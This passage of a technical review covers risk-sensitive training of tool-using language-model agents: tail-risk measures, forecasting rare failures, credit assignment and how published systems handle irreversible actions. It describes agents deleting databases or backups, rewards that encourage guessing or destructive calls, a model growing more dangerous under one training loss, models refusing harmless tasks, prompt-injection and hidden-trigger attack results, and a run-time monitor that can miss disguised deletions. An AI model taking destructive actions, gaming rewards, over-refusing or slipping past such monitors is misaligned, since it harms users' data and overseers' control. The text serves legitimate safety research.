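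The first test of POTPG used a policy with a single parameter and minimised the average of the worst 0.2% of losses. Each update used 2,000 losses, so the sample average relied on only four of them, whereas POTPG could use between 40 and 420. Over 50 training runs, POTPG approached the best policy faster at all three values of ξ (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), with the largest advantage at 0.8, where the tail was heaviest. The test favoured POTPG because the losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

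In the second test, the agent had sold a stock option and managed the resulting risk over 26 simulated weeks. It chose what fraction of one component of that risk to cancel by buying other options, aiming to minimize the worst 0.1% of shortfalls. A brute-force calculation with a million simulations per candidate put the best fraction at about 0.60. Across 100 training runs, POTPG came closer to this fraction than the sample average did, though neither reached it, and POTPG's advantage was larger with 1,000 simulations per update than with 10,000.

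POTPG estimates the gradient by changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the simulation, which is impractical for a language model with billions of parameters. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) avoid this for a small neural network by differentiating the CVaR estimate directly. They also hedged an option and trained on the worst 0.1% of losses. In ordinary markets, their policy and one trained on the sample average both had a mean error of −1.31. In the most extreme 0.1% of market scenarios, their policy had a mean error of 10.03, compared with 17.49 for the other, and a largest error of 84.36, compared with 114.27.

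This method needs to know how each loss would change if the parameters changed slightly. A simulated market can provide that information, but a shell command can't, because it either deletes a folder or doesn't. A language-model agent would need a version based on the probabilities of its runs, like the CVaR gradient described earlier.

Other researchers have applied extreme value theory to different quantities. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) trains on the tail of the predicted return from each action. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits an extreme quantile of the cost and gives priority to extreme samples.

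These methods require near-misses that resemble the disaster. A yes-or-no cost can't identify them, because every harmless run scores 0. A cost measured in dollars lost can separate small harms from large ones, but thousands of deleted scratch files may not help much in estimating the chance of deleting a customer database.

### Making the worst failures predictable

The probability that a model will do something harmful can provide a finer scale, because it varies even among inputs on which the model behaves well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such scores to forecast how close a model will come to failure on its riskiest inputs after deployment. The method scores every evaluation input, takes the highest scores and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the share of inputs above each score:

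log S(x) ≈ a x + b

where S(x) is the share that score above x. If one input in 10 scores above 1, one in 100 above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 6.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe three sources of error in this forecast. The first is noise from the small number of top scores. The second is curvature, if the true tail bends away from the line. The third and most dangerous occurs when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation lacks, because the line then describes only the common inputs and the forecast is too low. They tested eleven language models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters on real prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the forecast underestimated the highest probability of starting a reply with an offensive word.

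Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that the simple forecast becomes accurate, because a better forecasting formula can't help when common inputs carry no information about rare ones. They repeatedly split a large set of training inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. The loss is the weighted squared difference between the forecast and actual highest scores in the simulated deployment.

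A model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, because higher evaluation scores raise a forecast that was too low. In a trial with a fixed split and no protection against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any part of the gradient that would raise an input's risk score.

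The researchers tested it in two settings. In a password game, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. In a gridworld, a small neural network had to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords or layouts. Calibration corrects the forecast with a formula learned from the training sets.

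| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | below 6 | 6 |
| Minimising risk or maximising return | below 6 | 15 |
| The same, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Training on the forecast error | about 60 | 14 |
| The same, with calibration | about 75 | 52 |

In the password game, training on the forecast error improved the forecast far more than training against leaks did, and both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The gridworld result is less clear because, without calibration, maximising return improved the forecast just as much. Training on the forecast error did make the worst layout safer, reducing the reward lost there by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for maximising return.

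The gridworld experiment computed each layout's risk exactly, which isn't possible for most agents. A version that estimated the risk from eight sampled runs per layout reduced the squared error by a factor of 21.8, compared with a factor of 7.6 for maximising return.

On the toxic prompts, the first attempts ruined the models' replies. A later version, which tries to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and Qwen3-0.6B could still answer normally. This version improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

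The training inputs have to include the rare kind of failure, so this method helps with future evaluations more than with discovering unknown dangers. Training against a risk score can also make the score less informative. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of the reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none.

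None of these experiments involved an agent that calls tools. For such an agent, the score could be the probability that its next command deletes data, which a trainer can often estimate before any deletion happens. But an agent can delete a folder with a shell command, a Python script or a library call, so the probability of any one of these would understate the risk. The risk also accumulates over the many commands in a single run.

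## Losses that accumulate over a long run

A small risk at every step can add up to a large one. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing a loss and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one loss in 500 steps is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Shorter runs carry a noticeable risk too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training divides credit among a model's actions, cites a software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns. If each turn had a 0.1% chance of causing a loss, about 6% of such runs would contain one. To match policy B's rate of one deletion in 200 runs, an agent that takes 500 steps would have to delete data no more than about once in 100,000 steps.

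The average total loss over a run doesn't depend on whether losses at different steps are independent. If each of 500 steps has a 0.1% chance of losing $100, the average total is $50. *CASEL* (2026) relies on this for a controller that decides before each tool call whether to run it, check it, ask somebody or refuse. The controller multiplies the estimated probability that the call is wrong by the estimated consequence, and a ledger can add up the results over the run.

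The size of the worst losses depends on whether errors cluster in the same run. If errors at each step are independent, the average loss in the worst 1% of runs is about $320. If one run in 1,000 starts from a misunderstanding that makes every step go wrong, that run loses $50,000, and the average over the worst 1% is $5,000. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so a ledger of expected losses would not show the difference.

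Risk also seems to grow more slowly with run length than it would if each turn's risk were independent. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents on 180 scenarios in which an attacker tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. Raising the limit from four turns to ten increased the share of unsafe runs from 43.3% to 49.4%. A constant, independent risk per turn would have increased it to about 76%. The likely reason is that some scenarios provoke a failure early and others hardly ever do. The clearest increase, from 62.9% to 80.0%, was in a category for errors that build up over several steps.

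### Blame for a single step

Suppose an agent succeeds in seven of eight runs, but in the eighth it takes 39 sound steps and then deletes a database at step 40. Standard GRPO gives all 40 steps of the failed run an advantage of −2.65, so it penalizes each sound step as much as the deletion. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". Safety training can have the same limitation, since *Learning When to Act or Refuse* computes its rewards only for whole runs.

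Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, argue that the blame nevertheless comes out right on average. (They are not the team that trained one text generator for many values of α.) Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake with probability q. It fails with probability p without the mistake and p + r with it. The average reward is then 1 − p − qr, but runs with the mistake average only 1 − p − r. The difference is −r(1 − q), and because the mistake occurs in a share q of runs, its expected advantage before GRPO's division is

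−q r (1 − q)

A mistake has a negative expected advantage whenever it raises the risk of failure and the agent doesn't always make it. A sound step that doesn't affect the outcome has an expected advantage of zero, because the penalty it receives in the run with the deletion is offset on average by the credit it receives in successful runs. Penalizing every step in a failed run equally therefore adds noise, which is a serious problem when deletions are rare, but it doesn't by itself teach the agent to avoid sound steps.

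The argument has limits. If the reward counts only completed tasks and a deletion helps complete them, r is negative and training encourages the deletion. The formula also leaves out division by the standard deviation, and that division was enough to reverse the sign in the earlier example of deleting a folder that usually had a backup.

Differences in run length can also distort training. *PORTool* (2025) proves that a GRPO-style update can make a step less likely even when every successful run requires it. For example, suppose all eight runs in a group contain such a step, and four succeed after 40 steps while four fail after 20. If the trainer averages over each run's tokens, each success pushes the step's probability up with a weight of about 1/40 and each failure pushes it down with a weight of about 1/20, so the update makes the step less likely overall.

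Liu and colleagues also studied why agents keep making some mistakes that training should discourage. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, their agent became more confident in some pointless repetitions as training went on. They attribute this to "gradient coupling", where an update that encourages a good action can also encourage a similar bad one because successive prompts differ by only one observation and there are few possible actions. When they updated the model on one example and measured the effect on others, the effect was strongest on examples with the same action in a different situation. They didn't test destructive actions, but rewarding an agent for deleting temporary folders might make it more likely to delete permanent ones.

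They model the coupling as a constant upward push c on the mistake's probability q, opposed by the correction qr(1 − q). The correction is strongest at q = 0.5. Above that, it weakens as the mistake becomes more common, so q can keep rising. Below that, it strengthens as the mistake becomes more common, so they call this the "safe regime". Even there, with r = 1 and c = 0.01, the mistake still settles at about 1% of decisions, which would be far too often for a mistaken deletion.

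Their remedy is to train the same model to classify actions as good or bad, so that it represents similar-looking actions differently. They tested it alone and together with GiGPO, a method that gives each step its own advantage. GiGPO looks for states that recur across runs of the same task and compares the rewards that followed. As *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) writes it, the advantage of a step is

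A(GRPO) + ω A(anchor)

where the second term comes from the comparison at the shared state and ω sets its weight. The table shows average success rates on ALFWorld and on ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science experiments, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | ScienceWorld, 1.5B | ScienceWorld, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.8% | 89.7% | 49.0% | 57.7% |
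| GRPO with classification | 86.5% | 92.0% | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| GiGPO | 87.0% | 92.4% | 53.4% | 62.5% |
| GiGPO with classification | 90.1% | 94.3% | 57.8% | 64.5% |

Both changes raised success rates, and classification helped most on kinds of task absent from training. These results don't measure rates of harm.

GiGPO would only partly correct the misplaced blame for the deleted database. If another run had reached the same state and made a copy first, GiGPO's second term would favour copying over deleting, but the 39 earlier steps would still get −2.65 from the first term. The comparison also requires states that recur, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and by step 40 the runs may have little in common. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* adds that small or unbalanced groups make the comparison unreliable.

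*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the balance between whole-run and step-level credit according to how unlikely each response was under the model. This raised success on household and shopping tasks. But if unlikely responses get more step-level credit, a delete command that had high probability under the model would be credited or blamed mostly for the outcome of the whole run.

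The most direct way to test a step is to restore the state before it and try a different one. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* does a version of this by running fresh continuations from states that a judge picks. Zhang shows that if the trainer restores the full state and continues both branches under the same rules, the average difference in reward between them is an unbiased estimate of the step's effect. Feeding the same text back to the model isn't enough, because it doesn't restore the files or the database.

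Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. In an example adapted from Zhang's proof, half of all folders have a hidden backup, and the agent happens to delete at once when there is a backup and copy first when there isn't. Every run succeeds. If deleting without a backup would have failed, deleting is the worse action on average. If deleting is always harmless and copying would have failed where the backup had filled the disk, deleting is the better action. The logs would be identical in both cases. Of the 42 methods that Zhang audited in full, only 10 explicitly address information missing from the log.

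When a detector can identify the harmful call, a trainer can avoid these comparisons and penalise only that call, as RLVP does. Graded penalties may also help training run smoothly, as *ToolSciVer* (2026) found for faulty tool calls under GRPO in a system that checks scientific claims. But a penalty on the final call can miss the cause. If the agent connected to the wrong server at step 3 and ran a reasonable clean-up command there at step 40, step 3 most needs correcting.

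### A plan that changes after the first step

A risk-averse agent may also abandon a good plan halfway through. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) defines decisions as time-consistent if the agent later makes the choices that its earlier plan assumed.

Suppose an agent migrates a database and then clears a folder. The migration loses data in 5% of runs, which gives a reward of −10. Copying the folder before deleting it gives a reward of −1. Deleting it without a copy gives a reward of 0 in 95% of cases and −10 in the other 5%. The developer wants to maximize the CVaR of the total reward at α = 10%.

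| After a failed migration | After a successful migration | CVaR of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | Copy first | −5.75 |
| Copy first | Copy first | −6.00 |
| Delete at once | Delete at once | −10.00 |
| Copy first | Delete at once | −10.25 |

The best plan is to copy first if the migration succeeds and delete immediately if it fails. A run with a failed migration is in the worst 10% whatever happens next, so CVaR weights all its outcomes equally and only their average matters. Deleting immediately has the better average (−0.5 compared with −1).

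If the migration fails and the agent then applies CVaR at 10% again to the rest of the task, copying scores −1 and deleting immediately scores −5, so the agent copies. An agent that always does this has a CVaR of −6.00 measured from the start, so it misses the best plan. Few developers would object, though, because the best plan requires the agent to become less careful once it has lost data.

CVaR training on whole runs optimises for the original plan because it ranks runs by their totals. This can conflict with the training signal from partial runs if the trainer also restores states from midway through and scores the continuations with the same α. After a failed migration, whole-run scoring would then reward deleting at once, while continuation scoring would reward copying.

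The entropic risk measure doesn't have this problem if the trainer doesn't discount rewards, because a past loss multiplies the exponentials of all later outcomes by the same factor. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that discounting brings the problem back. In their example, with β = −1, a decision maker repeatedly chooses between a risky gamble that pays 0 or 4 with equal probability and a safer one that pays 1 with 90% probability and 5 otherwise, and the payoffs shrink to a quarter of their size each time. The best policy takes the safer gamble once and the risky one from then on, because a fixed β has less effect as the stakes shrink.

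### Carrying the loss so far

One answer is to make the reward so far part of the state, as Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011. The agent starts with a budget b₁ = η, the threshold in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, and updates it after every reward:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − Rₜ

For a fixed η, the best policy minimises the expected value of (b)₊ at the end of the run. In the migration example, the right η is −1. After a failed migration, the budget is −1 + 10 = 9. Copying then leaves a shortfall of 10, while deleting at once leaves 9.5 on average, so the agent deletes. After a successful migration, copying leaves 0 and deleting at once leaves 0.45, so the agent copies. Both choices match the original plan.

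*Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) explains that the current state and the budget together contain everything about the past that a CVaR-optimal agent needs. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same update when learning from human preferences. However, Smith and Chapman note that the budget's range grows with the largest possible cumulative cost, which makes exact computation harder. The formula also gives a signal only at the end, which makes it harder to assign credit to earlier steps, according to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

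A related approach tracks an adjusted α instead of a budget. In the migration example, α would rise to 100% after a failure and fall to about 5.3% after a success. This approach can choose the wrong action. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a case where it estimates a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0, and so rejects an action whose true CVaR is 50. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) proves that a policy that depends only on the state and the adjusted α can't be optimal for every starting α. In its example, such a policy would have to take three different actions in the same situation.

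### Nesting the risk measure

The other answer is to apply the risk measure at every step, working backwards from the end. For two steps, the agent maximises

CVaR( R₁ + CVaR(R₂, given what happened at step 1) )

In the migration example, copying has the better inner CVaR in both cases, and the agent will still prefer it when it reaches that decision. Its behaviour is consistent, but it no longer optimises the tail of the total loss.

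The CVaR of the total reward can differ greatly from the nested value. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) considers a sequence of stages that each pay +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. With four stages and α = 10%, the CVaR of the total is about +0.9, because several losses in one run are rare. The nested value is −4, because each stage on its own has a CVaR of −1. Adding stages raises the CVaR of the total but lowers the nested value. An agent trained on the nested value would therefore avoid long tasks that are well worth doing, which is the same kind of inaction that fixed penalties can cause.

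If each of 500 independent steps has a 0.1% chance of losing $100, nesting at α = 1% values each step at a loss of $10 and the whole run at a loss of $5,000. This is 100 times the average loss, so nesting has the same effect here as multiplying a fixed penalty by 1/α. The CVaR was also $5,000 in the earlier case where all the steps went wrong together. Nesting does not account for the chance that good luck at some steps will offset bad luck at others.

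Gagne and Dayan compared the approaches in a gridworld with a lava pit. For the same α, the nested agent took the widest detour. The agent that optimised the CVaR of the total took more risk at first and, if it survived, stayed further from the lava later. This is the same pattern as in the migration example, where good luck calls for more caution.

Time consistency alone doesn't favour either approach. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that for any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, there are nested risk measures under which it is time-consistent. A developer therefore has to decide whether they are concerned about the total damage of a run or the danger of each step.

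### Whether the context can hold the record

A language-model agent may not need a separate budget variable, because its context already contains its past actions and what the tools returned. But the context shows the results of those actions only as the tools reported them. In the disk-space example, deleting the only copy of the company's records returned an empty line. The 64-turn runs that Zhang cites used about 131,000 tokens each, and a system that shortens old messages to save space may also cut any mention of a loss.

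A trainer could instead use the detectors that supply the costs to write a running total into the prompt. The model would still have to learn to act on that total, and the prompt was the least effective place to supply α in the earlier text-generation tests. Explicit records may also fail to solve wider memory problems. *MemRiskBench* (2026) measures memory failures in 120 scripted episodes but leaves open whether tracking constraints explicitly would reduce them.

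### Losses that appear after the episode

Training environments usually reset after every run, so the reward doesn't reflect damage that appears later. Suppose an agent can free disk space by deleting the last backup, for a reward of 1, or by clearing temporary files, for 0.9. During each of the next 20 tasks, the database has a 1% chance of failing, and losing it without a backup gives a reward of −10. Deleting the backup then has an 18% chance of leading to a loss, which lowers the expected total reward by 1.8. But if the trainer restores the backup before the next task, the agent learns to delete it.

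A program that compares snapshots could penalize the missing backup at the end of the run if someone had listed backups among the things to keep. A trainer could also keep one environment for a chain of 20 tasks and score the whole chain. That would expose consequences nobody had listed, but the computing time for 2,048 single tasks would yield only about 100 chains, and the action that caused a loss could have happened many tasks earlier.

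A third option is to drop episodes. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns from a single unbroken trajectory and minimises the CVaR of the cost per period once the system reaches a steady state. An earlier paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022), motivates this measure by noting that people care about costs along the way as well as the final total. The 2026 method updates a cost threshold, a table of action values and the policy after each step. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, it came closer to the optimal CVaR than an earlier method.

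Long-run CVaR would include the later database failure, but it doesn't measure accumulated loss. A system that loses $1,000 on one day in 100 has the same long-run CVaR whether the bad days are scattered or come ten in a row, even though ten consecutive losses might bankrupt a small company. The method also needs a separate table entry for every state and action, which is impossible when the state is an agent's whole context.

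### A shared budget at run time

TAS, a method from *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), tracks accumulated risk while an agent is in use. It screens each proposed action and doesn't train the agent.

TAS gives each step a cost based on rules and on a score from another language model. The rules start from a base of 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on how dangerous the tool call looks. They multiply it by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for an irreversible action, with further increases for personal data and outside recipients. By the rules alone, deleting an ordinary internal file would have a cost of about 6 × 2.2 = 13.2.

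All steps share a budget of 20. Before an action runs, TAS samples 200 candidate outputs for it, scores them and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If this average is less than the remaining budget, the action runs. If it is more, TAS returns to the state before the action and has the agent try something else. After several rejections, for example three, TAS gives a safe standard reply and ends the run.

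A step that uses much of its budget makes TAS stricter for the rest of the run, whereas the CVaR-optimal plan became less careful after a loss. However, TAS looks only one step ahead, so it may approve an action that uses little of the budget but makes a dangerous action unavoidable later. A fixed budget also suits short runs better than long ones. By the rules alone, a harmless search uses 0.4 units, so 50 searches would use up the whole budget.

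Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly against attempts to misdirect agents through the user's input, the text that tools return, or a hidden trigger. The Agent Security Bench figures are averages over four models.

| Test | No defence | TAS |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, attacks through the input | 76.9% succeed | 45.2% succeed |
| Agent Security Bench, attacks through tool output | 48.6% succeed | 29.7% succeed |
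| Agent Security Bench, hidden triggers | 85.2% succeed | 35.2% succeed |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.5% succeed | 3.9% succeed |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.8% succeed | 1.4% succeed |
| Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2 | safety score 0.625 | safety score 0.908 |

Without attacks, the agents completed about as many tasks on Agent Security Bench as before, 63.6% compared with 61.8%, but TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation. The paper's text reports average improvements of 48% and 70% for the first two kinds of attack, but the averages in its table work out to 41% and 39%.

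The reason for the gains is less clear. When the researchers replaced the tail measure with an average, attacks through the input succeeded 78.9% of the time, slightly more than with no defence. But an average is lower than a tail measure of the same costs, so the same budget blocks fewer actions, and a fair comparison would use a smaller budget for the average. Removing the spectral weights raised the success rate of these attacks on GPT-4o from 40.4% to 67.5%. This is surprising because the largest weight within the worst 5% is only about 5% higher than the smallest, so the measure is almost the same as CVaR.

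TAS depends heavily on its risk scorer. In Pan and colleagues' plots, TAS has a much smaller tail of risky steps than other defences, but the same scorer produced the plotted costs. When they changed 10% of the scores at random, attack success barely changed and task completion fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. Random errors partly cancel over 200 samples, but a scorer that always missed a deletion inside a Python script would miss it in every sample.

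The TAS budget covers one workflow, but losses can also accumulate across many. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a single account shared by all of a customer's agents. A trusted program subtracts the unrecoverable part of each loss from this account. In a controlled study, separate checks on each action let a fleet of agents exceed the customer's risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared account kept every run within the limit as long as it charged each action correctly. Mohammadi regards setting those charges as the main unsolved problem.

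## What published agent training does about irreversible actions

Three recent papers explain how to train tool-using agents to maximise an average reward. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for business software. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to handle customers' requests at an online shop. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* presents MOSAIC, a method that teaches agents to check risky actions and refuse harmful requests. OpenAI has published less about how it trains its coding agents, but its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a reward aimed at preventing one kind of data loss.

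| System | What training maximises | How a wrong, irreversible change affects the reward | Training environment | Published measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koa | Average share of the request resolved, or a matching final state | No separate penalty, except a reward of zero in one mode | Simulated customers and tools | None apart from task success |
| SENTINEL | Average task success, less small penalties | Counts as a failed task | Simulated shop with a database | None apart from task success |
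| MOSAIC | Average composite reward | Loses comparisons with safer runs | Simulated tools, some with attacks | Malicious tasks, injected instructions, privacy leaks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Not stated | Loses a bonus if it reverts the user's edits | Coding tasks with a simulated user | Share of tests without a destructive action |

### Koa

Salesforce trained an open model with 120 billion parameters using a variant of GRPO. In most of the training environments, a second, frozen model simulates the customer, generates the tools' replies and grades the result. The customer's request is a list of numbered questions, and the reward is the share that the second model marks as resolved. If the agent makes the same tool call twice in a row, the reward is zero.

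This formula has no term for unwanted changes. An agent that resolves everything a customer asked for but also cancels an unrelated order can still earn the full reward, whereas an agent that repeated a harmless search would earn nothing. Another environment compares the final state of the data with a reference and gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. That check catches the extra cancellation but gives the same score to an agent that did nothing.

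One training mode does target premature changes. The trainer withholds a tool that the agent needs, so the agent has to explain the problem or ask the customer for information. The reward is zero if the agent makes a state-changing call too early. Otherwise, the reward depends on whether the agent uses the missing tool correctly in a later turn. Correcting a phone number too early gets the same zero reward as issuing a refund too early, because the rule is the same for all state-changing calls.

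Koa's trainer also computes advantages differently from standard GRPO. It compares each run with the mean and standard deviation of the other runs only:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the others) / standard deviation of the others

It then clips the result to between −c and c. In the earlier group of eight, with four successes, three harmless failures and one deletion scored −10, the deletion would get roughly −20 before clipping, compared with −2.62 under GRPO. A worse deletion would get a proportionally lower number, because its own reward no longer increases the divisor. This normalisation therefore preserves differences in severity up to the limit c, although the gap between a success and a harmless failure still shrinks to about 0.3. Koa's training doesn't use this property, however, because its rewards never fall below zero.

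If seven runs succeed and one scores zero, the other seven scores have a standard deviation of zero, so the trainer skips the division. The failed run gets an advantage of −1 (if c is at least 1), whereas GRPO would give it −2.65. Koa's training therefore penalizes a rare failure less than half as much as GRPO would.

On a benchmark of 97 business tasks, Koa succeeded on 87%, compared with 79% for the original model, a difference of seven tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 91%. A task counts as a success only if the agent also avoided forbidden actions, but the results don't separate failures caused by forbidden actions from harmless ones.

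One test in a different benchmark measures whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of the available ones fits the request. The model scored about 72% before training on Salesforce's own workflows and 63% afterwards. Chen and colleagues note that their reward favours acting through tools, and that this affects which benchmark categories' scores rise or fall. The drop gives some reason for concern, because a needless call does no damage if the tool runs a search but could do harm if it deletes records.

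### SENTINEL

SENTINEL uses an agent's failures to generate new training tasks. One language model reads samples of failed and successful runs and looks for recurring mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product variant or changing the wrong order. Another model finds a valid sequence of tool calls in a simulated shop and writes a customer request that should provoke one of these mistakes. The agent then trains on these tasks using GRPO with a group size of eight.

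The main reward is 1 if the shop's database ends in the required state and the agent has told the customer what they need to know, and 0 otherwise. The trainer subtracts 0.5 if the agent changed something without first authenticating the customer, and smaller amounts for faults such as repeated calls. If a customer wants to cancel an order, the possible outcomes score as follows, ignoring the smaller penalties.

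| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Authenticates the customer and cancels the right order | 1 |
| Cancels the right order without authentication | 0.5 |
| Gives up without changing anything | 0 |
| Authenticates the customer and cancels the wrong order | 0 |
| Cancels the wrong order without authentication | −0.5 |

The reward encourages guessing because giving up and cancelling the wrong order both score 0. If the customer's description fits two orders and the agent can't find out which one they mean, cancelling one at random has an expected reward of 0.5, while declining scores 0. An agent that can ask has a reason to, since knowing the right order raises its expected reward to 1.

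Wang and colleagues define a failure as a run that scores below 0.5. With the penalty for skipping authentication, a run that cancels the right order scores exactly 0.5, so the failure analysis would count it as a success unless another penalty applied. The GRPO update would still favour runs that authenticated the customer.

As in Koa's training, the trainer discards groups in which every run has the same result. If all eight runs of a task cancel the wrong order, that group contributes nothing to the update. The failure analysis can still detect the mistake and generate an easier variant of the task, which is an advantage over training on a fixed set of tasks.

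The researchers tested SENTINEL with a 4-billion-parameter model on the retail part of Tau2-Bench, a customer-service benchmark. Pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task.

| Method | Pass^1 | Pass^2 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.4% | 51.6% | 43.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 55.6% | 47.4% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |

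SENTINEL raised Pass^1 from 74.3% to 78.1% in a model already trained on example conversations, while training on general tasks lowered it to 68.1%. Targeting observed mistakes made the agent more reliable on this benchmark, but these figures don't measure how many of the remaining failures changed the wrong record.

Rare mistakes are harder for this method to find. It analyzes failures after every 1,536 runs (12 batches of 128). An agent that makes a certain mistake in 0.5% of runs would make it about eight times in that period. At a rate of one in 10,000, there would be only a 14% chance of seeing it even once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss rare situations and suggest adding a few deliberately designed stress tests.

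### MOSAIC

MOSAIC lets an agent write a safety check before acting, which covers, for example, whether the action is irreversible. The agent can also end the task by calling a refusal tool. The training tasks come from Agent-SafetyBench, which has about 2,000 tasks in 349 simulated environments. Some of the tasks are harmless, some are malicious, and others have both a safe and an unsafe solution.

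The trainer samples four runs of each task, and a language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate run. A win earns one point and a tie half a point, so a run earns between 0 and 3 points. The total reward also includes up to 2 points for correct formatting, minus a penalty for long turns.

The comparisons can distinguish between two destructive runs, which a yes-or-no check can't. If two of four runs are equally safe, the third deletes a scratch file and the fourth deletes a database, the judge can give them 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0 points. But the points reflect only the order of the runs. The fourth run would still get 0 if it had deleted a slightly more important scratch file instead of the database.

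The scores also aren't comparable between tasks, because the runs in each group split six points among themselves. The least careful of four harmless runs can score 0, the same as a run that wiped a database in another group. A tail objective that pooled these scores across tasks would therefore treat some harmless runs as disasters.

This reward's length penalty is 3 points for a turn of 1,600 tokens, as much as a run can gain by winning all its comparisons. The penalty helped one model, Qwen3-4B. On harmless tasks, its average turn fell from more than 1,000 tokens before training to 262 afterwards, and it completed far more of the tasks. However, a designer who wants agents to think carefully before an irreversible action might want a smaller penalty.

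The table shows each score before and after training. AgentHarm gives agents malicious tasks and harmless counterparts, and its harm score measures how far they carry out the malicious ones. The last two columns come from Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Harm score | Malicious tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Attacks through the prompt that succeed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
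| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |

In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, training halved Qwen2.5's harm score but raised Phi-4's by half. Phi-4 had refused many harmless requests before training, and it became more useful but less safe. The paper describes these results as correcting each model's main weakness. A developer mainly worried about irreversible harm would probably consider Phi-4 worse after training.

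To test the value of comparisons, the researchers also trained Qwen2.5 with a judge that scored each run separately. This version had a harm score of 0.14 and refused 79% of malicious tasks, compared with 0.09 and 87% for the version trained on comparisons. They argue that separate scores often don't reflect when a problem occurred. For example, an agent that follows a planted instruction and stops late may get about the same score as one that refuses immediately. The evidence comes from one model, but it suggests that the form of the loss signal can matter even when the objective remains an average.

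The explicit safety checks explain less of the improvement. Removing them made Qwen2.5 less safe, but Qwen3 wrote such a check on only 0.1% of turns in AgentHarm after training, so its gains must have come from something else.

None of these tests measures accidental damage during legitimate work, such as deleting the wrong folder, and an agent that refuses to help criminals can still cause it.

### OpenAI's training against data loss

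OpenAI noticed that its Codex models, which write and run code, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files during a task. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This makes a dangerous situation more common in training, as earlier methods for rare harms do. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line program for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user.

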